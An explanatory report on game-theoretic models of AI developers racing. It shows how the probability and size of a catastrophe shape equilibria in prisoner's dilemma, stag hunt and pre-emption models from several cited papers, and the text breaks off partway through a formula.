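# Catastrophe probability in game-theoretic models of AI developers' safety choices

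## How a disaster probability enters a firm's expected payoff

Game-theoretic models of AI development describe how companies competing to build a powerful AI system decide how much care to take. Taking care slows development, so a careful developer may lose the race to a less careful one. Neglecting safety raises the chance of a catastrophe, which may ruin only the careless developer or everybody. This line of work goes back at least to *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which teams give up safety for speed. Later authors have replaced the teams with firms, states and laboratories but kept much the same arithmetic.

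The models bear on a current dispute about whether to slow AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for "pacing the frontier", which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes as slowing AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Critics of any such slowdown argue that nobody will stop, even if everybody can see that the race might end in disaster, because a rival would carry on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets out this argument for states and finds that it holds only for some payoffs.

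A firm's expected payoff depends heavily on the disaster probability, the chance that development ends in catastrophe. This probability is p_U if development was unsafe. Careful development can also go wrong, and p_S, the residual risk, is the disaster probability if development was safe. The first firm to reach the decisive AI system gains a prize, V. In a disaster, a firm loses D, the disaster loss, and also misses the prize.

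### Expected payoffs and best replies

An expected payoff is a weighted average. Multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Take a firm with no rivals, which can either develop an AI system unsafely or leave it alone. Its expected payoff from going ahead is

(1 − p_U)V − p_U·D.

The disaster probability lowers the firm's expected payoff by reducing the chance of collecting the prize, V, and adding a chance of the loss, D. With V = 1 and D = 4, a 10% risk gives an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the firm goes ahead. The expected payoff falls to zero when the risk reaches V/(V + D), which is 20% in this example, and above that the firm does better not to proceed.

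The same firm might also have a safe method that takes longer but wins the same prize. If waiting doesn't reduce its payoff, the firm prefers the safe method whenever p_S is below p_U, however small both risks are. So in this simple setting, only a rival can make unsafe development attractive.

When a firm has a rival, its payoff also depends on what the rival does. A *best reply* is the choice that gives a firm its highest expected payoff, taking the rival's choice as fixed. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which each firm's choice is a best reply to the other's, so neither gains by switching alone. A *safe equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which every firm develops safely. A choice is *dominant* if it is the best reply whatever the rival does.

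Nothing in these definitions makes an equilibrium good for the firms in it. Two firms can sit in one that both of them dislike.

### Four kinds of game

When two firms each choose to be safe or unsafe, each firm has four possible payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives their usual labels. Applied to AI development, R (reward) is what each firm expects when both are safe, and P (punishment) is what each expects when both are unsafe. When only one firm is safe, the unsafe firm expects T (temptation) and the safe firm expects S (the sucker's payoff).

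*Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (Mengesha, Sun and Roy, 2025) lists the four orderings that matter for AI races, along with several others.

- In a **prisoner's dilemma**, T > R > P > S. Unsafe development is dominant, yet both firms would be better off if both were safe.
- In a **stag hunt**, R beats T and P beats S, with R the best payoff of all. Each firm wants to match the other, so mutual safety and mutual unsafety are both equilibria, and both firms prefer the safe one.
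- In a **deadlock**, T > P > R > S. Unsafe development is dominant and the firms also prefer the result, which leaves no dilemma to solve.
- In **harmony**, safe development is dominant. Mengesha and colleagues give the ordering R > S > T > P, though dominance itself needs only R > T and S > P.

A change in risk alone can turn a race from one type of game into another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race in which each round has payoffs T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. This is a deadlock, because two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones if disaster is left aside. But unsafe rounds add to a player's private risk of losing everything at the end. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping the loss. The two totals are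 equal when the risk is 1 − 59/68, or about 13%. Above that risk, both players would do better if both played safe, even though the unsafe move still has the higher payoff in every round.

### Four choices every modeller makes

A modeler must decide what event a disaster probability refers to, and whom the disaster hurts, before including it in a firm's payoff. This involves four decisions, and published models differ on all of them.

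Models differ in whose conduct sets the probability of disaster. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) analyse two cases. Either every firm carries its own independent risk of causing a disaster, or only the winner of the race can cause one. If two firms each run a 10% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, in the first case and 10% in the second. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a third rule in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. In their game, if either country accelerates, both bear a fixed expected cost, which stays the same if the other country accelerates too.

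Models also differ in whether a disaster harms every firm, regardless of who caused it, or only the firm that developed unsafely. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), for example, only the participants who took risks lose their benefits when disaster strikes, and they lose all of them. The size of the loss varies too. Armstrong and colleagues give every team a payoff of zero in a disaster, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out amounts to assuming that the disaster affects all firms equally. Jensen and colleagues subtract a separate disaster loss for each player, and Roussel and colleagues let that loss exceed the value of winning, so that extinction can be worse than finishing second.

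A model must also assign a disaster probability to the safe option, and many authors set it to zero. Roussel and colleagues, for example, assign a 15% risk to racing and none to a moratorium. Using zero simplifies the algebra but probably understates the risk, since a firm can follow every known precaution and still have those precautions fail. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a residual risk that shrinks as developers spend longer on safety, quickly at first and then more slowly.

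Finally, the models differ in when a disaster can happen. Most of the simple ones have a single random draw at the end, when somebody builds the system and it either works or causes a catastrophe. In others, the risk accumulates during development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for example, weights each moment's profit by the probability that no disaster has happened yet.

### A race between two firms

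The following example is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are not real-world estimates. Two firms choose safe or unsafe development, simultaneously and only once, and one of them wins. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If they choose differently, the unsafe firm wins with probability w = 0.8. The probability of disaster is p_U if the winner chose unsafe development and p_S if it chose safe development. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize of V = 1 and the loser gets nothing. If there is a disaster, neither firm gets the prize and each loses D = 4.

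That gives four expected payoffs:

- Both safe: ½(1 − p_S)V − p_S·D
- Unsafe against a safe rival: w(1 − p_U)V − [w·p_U + (1 − w)p_S]D
- Safe against an unsafe rival: (1 − w)(1 − p_S)V − [w·p_U + (1 − w)p_S]D
- Both unsafe: ½(1 − p_U)V − p_U·D

The term in square brackets is the overall probability of disaster when one firm is careful and the other is careless. It is the same for both firms, so the careful firm is fully exposed to the risk its rival adds.

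When is mutual safety an equilibrium? A firm facing a safe rival must do at least as well by staying safe as by cutting corners. With the numbers put in, that means

0.5(1 − p_S) − 4p_S ≥ 0.8(1 − p_U) − 3.2p_U − 0.8p_S,

which simplifies to 4p_U ≥ 0.3 + 3.7p_S. For a residual risk of 2% the right-hand side is 0.374, so mutual safety becomes an equilibrium once p_U reaches 9.35%, or about 9.4%. Call this the lower threshold.

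Mutual unsafety is a separate matter. It stops being an equilibrium when a firm facing an unsafe rival would rather be safe:

0.2(1 − p_S) − 3.2p_U − 0.8p_S > 0.5(1 − p_U) − 4p_U,

or 1.3p_U > 0.3 + p_S. With p_S at 2% that happens above 0.32/1.3, about 24.6%, which is the upper threshold.

In both conditions, 0.3 is the change in a firm's chance of winning when it switches between being careful and cutting corners. The conditions differ in how much that switch changes the risk of disaster. If the rival is safe, cutting corners raises the risk most of the way from p_S to p_U. Being careful against an unsafe rival lowers it by only a fifth of that distance, because the rival still wins four times out of five. So p_U must be much higher to make a firm careful when its rival is unsafe than to keep it careful when its rival is safe.

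Here are the payoffs at three levels of p_U, with p_S held at 2%:

| p_U | Both safe (R) | Unsafe against safe (T) | Safe against unsafe (S) | Both unsafe (P) | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.410 | 0.584 | 0.020 | 0.275 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | 0.410 | 0.184 | −0.300 | −0.175 | Stag hunt |
| 30% | 0.410 | −0.416 | −0.780 | −0.850 | Harmony |

Deadlock never appears when p_U is above p_S. Some firm wins the race whatever the firms choose, so two careful firms share the same prize as two careless ones, at lower risk. To produce a deadlock, a modeller has to give mutual caution a disadvantage, for instance by having both firms give up the prize or wait for it.

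When p_U is between 9.4% and 24.6%, there are two equilibria, and which one the firms reach depends on what each expects the other to do as well as on the payoffs. Just above the lower threshold, the safe equilibrium exists but requires each firm to be very confident that the other will be safe. At p_U = 10%, a firm does better to be safe only if it thinks the probability that its rival is safe is at least 88%. This minimum falls to 36% at p_U = 15% and to about 12% at p_U = 20%. A firm that considers its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe would switch to safety at a p_U of about 13.1%.

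Roussel and colleagues use an expected-payoff formula of the same form, but they fix the risk of racing at 15% and ask how bad a disaster must be for states to pause. Suppose two states are equally capable, the race is winner-take-all, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels they plot. Their formulas then make a mutual pause stable once the harm from a disaster reaches about 1.6 times the value of winning. For a state to pause while its rival races, the harm must reach about 8.9 times that value. They call the region where both states pause regardless of what the other does "Safe Harmony", and the region where each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause "Trust".

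### What moves the thresholds

For other numbers, the general conditions are as follows. Mutual safety is an equilibrium when

p_U ≥ [(w − ½)V + p_S(½V + wD)] / [w(V + D)],

and mutual unsafety stops being one when

p_U > [(w − ½)V + (1 − w)p_S(V + D)] / [½V + (1 − w)D].

The table changes one assumption of the example at a time and keeps the others fixed. The last three rows change the rules about conduct and loss, so they need new payoff formulas in place of these two.

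| Assumption changed | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None (p_S = 2%, D = 4, w = 0.8) | 9.4% | 24.6% |
| No residual risk (p_S = 0) | 7.5% | 23.1% |
| Higher residual risk (p_S = 10%) | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| No loss beyond the prize (D = 0) | 38.8% | 60.8% |
| Smaller advantage from being unsafe (w = 0.6) | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| Only the firm that caused the disaster loses D | 8.8% | 12.8% |
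| Each firm carries its own independent risk | 8.1% | 8.5% |
| One unsafe firm is enough to make the risk p_U | 8.1% | None |

Raising the residual risk under careful development, p_S, from 2% to 10% raises the lower threshold from 9.4% to 16.8% and the upper one from 24.6% to 30.8%, but each threshold's distance from p_S changes little. Mutual safety needs a gap between the safe and unsafe risks of 7.35 percentage points in the first case and 6.75 in the second. Firms in this game respond much more to how much risk their care removes than to the absolute level of danger. If everyone agrees that the risk of catastrophe under unsafe development, p_U, is 12%, a safe equilibrium exists when p_S is 2%. When p_S is 10%, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though their world is more dangerous. An estimate of p_U alone is therefore not enough to determine which game they are playing.

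The disaster loss has a larger effect than the residual risk. With D = 0, a catastrophe is no worse for a firm than coming second, and mutual safety becomes an equilibrium only when unsafe development has a nearly 40% chance of catastrophe. As D grows, both thresholds fall towards p_S. At D = 99 they are 2.4% and 3.4%, so a firm that regards extinction as 99 times as bad as winning is good will choose safe development for almost any real reduction in risk, whatever its rival does.

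The lower threshold is almost the same whether the loss is shared or falls only on the firm that caused the disaster, but the upper one differs by roughly a factor of two. If only the firm that caused the disaster is ruined, a careful firm with a reckless rival avoids the loss. If the loss is shared, being careful mostly does not protect it, so it has less reason to be the only careful firm.

The rule about conduct matters most for the upper threshold. If each firm carries its own independent risk, a careful firm removes its own contribution whatever the other does, and the range of risk with two equilibria shrinks to less than half a percentage point. If one unsafe firm is enough to create the full risk, a firm facing an unsafe rival can't reduce that risk by being careful and only loses the race more often, so mutual unsafety remains an equilibrium at every risk short of certainty. Abraham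 and colleagues use the second rule, and in all the versions they analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. Their game is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain from being likelier to come first exceeds the shared loss. When the loss is larger, it is a coordination game with the payoff ordering of a stag hunt. It is a harmony game only if the slower country is likelier to win, which they regard as unrealistic.

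*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also finds harmony only where disaster is certain, but for a different reason. In its model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and a player that pauses while its rival builds cannot win, so pausing alone does not reduce the risk. In a comment under the post, its author adds that the result changes if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause a disaster. Harmony can then hold at every disaster probability above a threshold, which depends on how likely the loser's system is to cause a disaster.

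## Build or pause: a one-shot game with a shared disaster

In the two-firm race above, somebody always builds the system. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives the simplest treatment of a game in which the players can also choose not to build it. Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, posted it in August 2026. The two players can be countries, such as the United States and China, or companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Each decides once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to build a superintelligent AI or to pause.

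If both players pause, each gets zero. If only one builds, it keeps control of its AI with probability 1 − p. It then wins V and the other player loses V, because Papenhausen assumes that the winner will use its AI to take from the loser. With probability p, the builder loses control and each player loses D. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system can cause a disaster. Pausing adds no risk, so p_S is zero here and p stands for p_U.

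### The V/(V + D) threshold

Against a rival that pauses, a builder is in the position of the firm with no rivals in the previous section, so building pays only if

p < V/(V + D).

The threshold is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good (D = V), 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Papenhausen considers 99 plausible and calls nine fairly conservative, since a disaster here means that humanity loses control of its future and probably dies out.

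If the rival builds, a player that pauses expects −(1 − p)V − pD. A player that builds is equally likely to gain or lose V, so those outcomes cancel and it expects −pD. Building is therefore better by (1 − p)V, which is positive whenever p is less than 1. The pD terms cancel in this comparison because the rival will run the risk anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* centres its analysis on this cancellation.

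A higher p can therefore turn the game from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but it can't remove the equilibrium in which both players build. The table shows the payoffs for V = 1 and D = 9. Its last column, calculated for this report, gives the lowest probability of the rival pausing at which a player does better by pausing too. That probability is (1 − p)V/(pD).

| p | Build against a pausing rival | Pause against a building rival | Both build | Kind of game | Confidence needed to pause |
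|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | −1.40 | −0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 20% | −1.00 | −2.60 | −1.80 | Stag hunt | 44% |
| 50% | −4.00 | −5.00 | −4.50 | Stag hunt | 11% |
| 90% | −8.00 | −8.20 | −8.10 | Stag hunt | 1% |

Even at a 90% probability of catastrophe, racing is still an equilibrium, because a player who is sure the other will build does better to build too. But the equilibrium is fragile. If either player sees more than about a 1% chance that the other will hold back, it does better to hold back too.

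### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is about companies, but the writers Papenhausen answers are mainly concerned with countries. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement for superintelligence would be extremely unstable because a party could so easily break out and gain a decisive lead.

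The other is Hunter Ash, whose argument starts from nuclear deterrence. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and it can retaliate if another country fires first. Ash argues that building superintelligence is the same act as firing it. A country that has paused has nothing to retaliate with if its rival builds in secret and succeeds, so the logic of deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

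*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* responds that the threshold is 50% only if D equals V. It adds that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race. That is correct, because the threshold applies to a player whose rival is pausing, and such a player can't lose the race.

Still, Ash's worry matters because the worse it is to lose, the more a player must trust its rival before pausing. If p = 20%, D = 9V and the harm from losing is V, a player should pause when it thinks the rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If the harm is 5V, the threshold rises to 71% (again this report's calculation). Both cases are stag hunts, and in the second a rumour of a secret project could easily be enough to restart the race. Papenhausen has shown that a mutual pause can be an equilibrium, but whether players would dare to rely on it depends partly on how bad it is to lose.

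Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt affects what an agreement would have to do. In a prisoner's dilemma it needs penalties for cheating, while in a stag hunt the hard part is verification. Anthropic's stated preferences fit a stag hunt. In an essay quoted by Lawfare, the company says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, though a statement of intent is easy to make. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Those tools would be useful in either game.

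Several authors had already preferred the stag hunt as a model for countries, for different reasons. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions that would motivate the United States to race, that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that these assumptions also make a race more likely to end in a war between great powers, a loss of control or damage to liberal democracy. In the terms used here, a bigger V also brings a bigger expected loss, so raising the stakes need not favour racing. Only part of this argument applies to firms, because two companies may jointly raise the risk of losing control but don't go to war with each other.

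A commentary in Fortune (2026) also compares global AI competition to a stag hunt, but because countries gain more by working together. That reasoning assumes a higher reward for mutual cooperation and doesn't require a disaster. It is a weaker argument for a pause, since most of the benefits of cooperating on AI come from building it.

### If the loser's system is dangerous too

Papenhausen's result that building is always the best reply to a builder depends on the assumption that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent it from appearing. This assumption fits a single sudden breakthrough better than a market in which several companies run systems of similar strength at the same time, any of which might escape control. Roussel and colleagues, whose moratorium model is discussed below, list the same limitation in their own work.

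The following extension, which is this report's own calculation, puts a number on the threshold for harmony that Papenhausen mentions in a comment. Suppose both players build. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability p. If it doesn't, the loser's system does so with probability rp, where r is the danger from the loser's system relative to the winner's. Gains and losses from the race still cancel, so each player expects

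−pD − (1 − p)rpD.

A player that pauses against a builder expects −(1 − p)V − pD, as before. Pausing is better when rpD is greater than V, or

p > V/(rD).

With D = 9V and r = 0.5, the threshold is about 22%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below 10%, a stag hunt between 10% and 22%, and a harmony game above 22%, where both developers pause whatever they expect the other to do. If the loser's system is as dangerous as the winner's (r = 1), the harmony game begins at about 11%. If r is less than one ninth, the game is never a harmony game, because the extra danger from a second system is too small to outweigh the disadvantage of losing.

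The calculation assumes that the loser loses as much as the winner gains, which suits hostile states better than companies. A company that comes second may only miss the prize. If the loser loses nothing, the harmony threshold becomes V/[r(V + 2D)], or about 10.5% for the same D and r, and the range with two equilibria almost disappears. The claim that a higher risk can never end the race therefore depends on an assumption that may well be false for firms whose systems would coexist.

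### Faster or slower: the RAND model

In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk, and neither can choose to stop. Exactly one of them is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. That country receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If they choose different paces, the slower one is first with probability x, where x is below one half.

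Both countries bear a fixed cost, c, if either accelerates. Abraham and colleagues never split c into a probability and a loss. A c of 0.9 could represent a 10% chance of losing 9 or a 1% chance of losing 90, and the countries would behave identically. The model therefore doesn't require a disaster probability, but this also obscures how much the results depend on one. To compare the model with the others, we can treat c as pD, where p is the risk of disaster that acceleration adds and D is the loss.

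Against a baseline rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from ½ to 1 − x. That improvement is worth (½ − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(½ − x)(A − B) > c,

and a stag hunt when c is the larger.

Suppose that x is 0.2, that A exceeds B by V, and that D is 9V. A mutual baseline is then an equilibrium once p is above 0.3/9, or about 3.3%, compared with 10% in Papenhausen's game. The threshold is higher in Papenhausen's game because the safe player gives up more. A lone builder takes a prize that would otherwise go to nobody, while a lone accelerator only improves its odds in a race that one of the two will win anyway. On these numbers, firms could sustain an agreement to develop carefully at a third of the risk needed to sustain an agreement to develop nothing.

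The repeated version lets the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and gives them some income from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let q be the probability that a round passes without AGI. If each country has to stick with its first choice, a mutual baseline is an equilibrium when

[(1 − q)/q] × [(½ − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F,

where C is a country's income per round when both go slowly and F is its income per round when it alone accelerates. If going slowly earns more in the meantime, patience can sustain caution even when c is too small to do so in the one-shot game. But the effect works in both directions, and for companies it probably works against caution, because faster releases bring in sales. With a 10% chance of AGI per round, nine rounds pass on average before the round in which it arrives. An extra income of 5% of the prize per round then adds 45% of the prize to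 the reward for accelerating. In the example above, the threshold rises from 3.3% to about 8.3%.

The countries can also react to each other. Under a "grim trigger" strategy both go slowly until one accelerates, and from then on both accelerate for good. A cheat now has an advantage only if AGI happens to arrive in the round of cheating, because the rival catches up in the next one. If income in the meantime is the same for every choice, the condition for caution shrinks to

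c > (1 − q)(½ − x)(A − B).

With the same 10% chance per round, the threshold falls tenfold, to about 0.33%. The conditions come from Abraham and colleagues, but the percentages are this report's. Each side can respond this quickly only if it can see what the other is doing, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so heavily. If a company takes ten rounds to notice that a rival has sped up, most of the benefit is gone.

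Repeated play doesn't help in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the dominant policy is mutual sabotage. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation may appear only once the model includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time. This pessimistic result doesn't transfer easily to firms, because sabotage and pre-emptive strikes are things states do.

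### A moratorium in each state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues fix the risk from racing at 15% and vary everything else. Winning safely is worth 1, so the harm from uncontrolled AI in their model corresponds to D/V. Three other quantities matter. The *capability gap* is how far the leading state is ahead. The *winner's advantage* runs from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. *Technological uncertainty* determines how reliably a lead or a sprint leads to victory. A state that races against an equally capable rival that pauses wins 82% of the time at the lower of the two plotted levels of uncertainty and 68% at the higher.

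Besides Safe Harmony and Trust, the possible outcomes are "Preemption", where a mutual race is the only stable result, and "Subversion", where the leader pauses and the laggard races. The table gives the harm, as a multiple of the value of winning, at which two equally capable states change their behaviour. The figures are this report's calculations from the paper's formulas.

| Assumptions | A mutual pause is stable from | Pausing is best even against a racing rival from |
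|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, lower uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, lower uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Uncertainty favours caution because a sprint that may not work is less worth the risk of a catastrophe. A clear lead makes the leader more careful and the laggard more reckless. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, in a winner-take-all race with lower uncertainty. Below a harm of about 1.4, both race. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard takes advantage by racing. Above 3.6, both pause.

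Pausing means different things in these models. In Papenhausen's game, two pausing players build nothing and get nothing. In the moratorium paper, two pausing states share the full value of a safe win, and a state that pauses against an equal racer still wins 18% of the time. Pausing there is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. A careful state that happens to win prevents the catastrophe, which is why pausing can be the best reply to a racer in that model but not in the other two.

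The next table gives the smallest D/V at which each kind of caution is stable in each model. The disaster probability is 15%, the slower country's chance in the RAND model is 18%, and the loser gets nothing in either model of states.

| Model | Safe alternative | Safe if the rival is safe | Safe even if the rival is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papenhausen | Build nothing | 5.7 | Never |
| Abraham and colleagues | Develop at baseline pace | 2.1 | Never |
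| Roussel and colleagues | Develop with maximum safety | 1.6 | 8.9 |

If a moratorium meant that both states gave up the prize permanently, the 1.6 in the last row would also become 5.7. The paper's result therefore supports a temporary halt, after which somebody builds the system safely, much more strongly than it supports an indefinite ban.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly see the harm as large. They cite the open letters of 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year, and the national safety institutes that followed. These are evidence of growing concern, but they don't measure D/V. Some of the concern may be about how likely a catastrophe is, which the model holds at 15%. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates, and *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of their paper, treats whether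 the conditions for a pause hold today as a separate question.

The players in this model are all states, but the algebra also works for firms if the inputs are changed. A company that comes second may keep its customers and license the winner's technology, which lowers the winner's advantage and makes a pause easier to sustain. But a company may also count less of the harm than a state would, which lowers D/V and makes a pause harder to sustain.

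### What if the prize is as large as the loss?

A commenter under Papenhausen's post objects that V might be at least as large as D. A disaster kills everyone alive, but a winner could use the resources of a large part of the universe according to its own values, and someone who counts value on that scale could rate the prize above the loss. If V were ten times D, building against a pausing rival would be better than pausing at any disaster probability below about 91%, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma across almost the whole range of probabilities.

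The commenter sets the objection aside because real decision-makers don't reason like this, then raises a more ordinary version of it. Getting superintelligence soon could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Papenhausen replies that most decision-makers, at least in government, don't consider life extension either, though the heads of AI companies might well. The commenter expects leaders to start thinking about immortality at about the same time as extinction, since both follow from taking superintelligence seriously.

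The reply works better for governments than for companies. It also concerns what leaders currently think about, which could change quickly. An executive who personally hopes for a cure for ageing has a reason to accept risks that a younger employee, or a citizen with no shares in the company, would refuse.

The players may also overestimate the prize. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for the party that does it. If the true V were half of what the players believe, a threshold they put at 10% would be about 5.3%, and at risks between those two figures they would race even though pausing would be better for them.

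Papenhausen also agrees with the commenter that losing to a rival with similar values may not be so bad. This does not change the V/(V + D) threshold, but it creates a deadlock at low risk, in which both players prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause. If losing carries no penalty and D is 9V, the deadlock occurs whenever p is below about 5.3%. Between 5.3% and 10% the players are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10% they are in a stag hunt. Companies seem more likely than hostile states to have rivals with similar values, so they may not want a mutual pause if they estimate the risk to be low.

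A company's D may be limited, because shareholders can lose no more money than their stake is worth. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* likewise assumes that a disaster only ends the firms' profits. Suppose a company counts only its market value, and winning would triple it. The prize V is then twice the company's present value and the loss D is the present value, so V/(V + D) is two thirds. Such a company would build while its rival paused, even at a 60% risk of killing everyone. The people who run it would presumably also count their own lives and their families', and the thresholds of 10% and 1% apply to firms only to the extent that those people do so.

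## Deployment timing: when a shared loss drops out of the decision

In the build-or-pause game, the size of a disaster stops mattering to a player that is sure its rival will build. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026), by the finance researcher David Tan, models this situation. The players are already racing, and each must decide when to deploy its system. Tan concludes that a shared catastrophe does not deter them, however large it is, because the loss cancels out of each player's decision. That reasoning is sound, but it depends on what a firm expects its rival to do if it waits.

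### Two payoffs with the same loss in them

Tan's players are two states, though the algebra is the same for two firms. Whoever deploys first is the leader and pays an investment cost, I. The other is the follower. The probability that the deployment is safe is

π = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment and λ, in this model, is the rate at which that research pays off. The disaster probability is 1 − π, which takes the place of both p_U and p_S, because the only difference between careful and careless development here is how long it lasts. With no safety research, disaster is certain. If λ is 0.5 per year, the risk halves every 1.4 years, so a system is 80% likely to be safe after 3.2 years and 90% likely after 4.6. The risk never reaches zero.

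If the system is safe, the follower gets a share f of the prize V and the leader gets the rest. If it isn't, both lose D. The expected payoffs are

- Leader: (1 − f)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: fπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's leaves

(1 − 2f)πV − I,

and D has gone. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". A firm that compares leading with following is choosing between two positions in which it is equally exposed to the disaster, so it looks only at the prize and the cost of getting it.

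### The pre-emption and break-even thresholds

Leading is better than following when the prize is above the *pre-emption threshold*,

V = I / [(1 − 2f)π].

Leading is better than a world in which nobody deploys when the prize is above the *break-even threshold*, which Tan calls the survival threshold:

V = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − f)π].

Suppose investment costs 1, the follower gets nothing, and deployment has an 80% chance of being safe. The pre-emption threshold is then 1/0.8 = 1.25, whatever the shared loss D. The break-even threshold rises with D, from (1 + 2)/0.8 = 3.75 when D = 10 to (1 + 20)/0.8 = 26.25 when D = 100.

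Suppose the prize is worth 2. With D = 10, the leader expects 1.6 − 2 − 1 = −1.4 and the follower expects −2. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but leading is better than following by 0.6, so each tries to go first. With D = 100, the leader expects −19.4 and the follower −20, so the difference is still 0.6.

Tan calls the range of prizes between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In this range a firm deploys to get ahead of its rival even though it expects to end up worse off than if neither had deployed. Tan's printed condition for the region to exist contains an algebraic slip. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, gives the correct one:

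D > fI / [(1 − 2f)(1 − π)].

If the follower gets nothing, the right-hand side is zero, so any shared loss creates a suicide region. In the example, D must exceed about 1.7 to create one if the follower gets a fifth of the prize.

The region widens as D grows, from 2.5 units of prize to 25 in the example. Tan emphasizes this, but a larger D doesn't cause any extra deployments. A firm facing a prize of 10 would deploy whether D is 10 or 100, though its expected payoff falls from a gain of 5 to a loss of 13.

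### Probability still counts

The chance of a disaster, unlike its size, affects the decision to pre-empt. In the table, I is 1 and the follower gets nothing.

| Disaster probability (1 − π) | Pre-emption threshold | Break-even threshold, D = 10 | Break-even threshold, D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 12.2 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| 50% | 2 | 12 | 102 |
| 80% | 5 | 45 | 405 |

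A higher probability of disaster makes a firm more reluctant to lead, but only because the firm is less likely to collect the prize. A 50% chance that the system would fail harmlessly would put the pre-emption threshold at 2, just as a 50% chance of disaster does. This reluctance is weak when the prize is large. If the prize is worth 100 times the investment, a firm prefers leading to following until the probability of disaster passes 99%.

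Tan uses the cancellation to argue that a "warning shot" would not stop the race. A warning shot is a limited AI disaster, such as a flash crash in financial markets or a power failure in hospitals. It would persuade firms that D is larger than they thought, but the pre-emption threshold doesn't depend on D. However, such an accident would presumably also make firms less confident that their systems are safe. If π fell from 80% to 50%, the threshold would rise from 1.25 to 2, which would hold back a firm facing a prize of 1.5 but not one facing a prize of 10. So Tan is probably right about large prizes, but only partly because of the cancellation. Tan also allows that a severe enough accident could lead governments to change the payoffs.

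### When a firm thinks it is safer than its rival

So far both firms have had the same π. Now suppose a firm believes that its own system would be safe with probability π_own and its rival's with the lower probability π_rival. If the follower gets no share of the prize, leading beats following by

π_own·V − I + D(π_own − π_rival).

D is back, but it now encourages the firm to hurry. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", the value to the firm of preventing a more dangerous deployment by somebody else. The pre-emption threshold becomes

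V = [I − D(π_own − π_rival)] / π_own.

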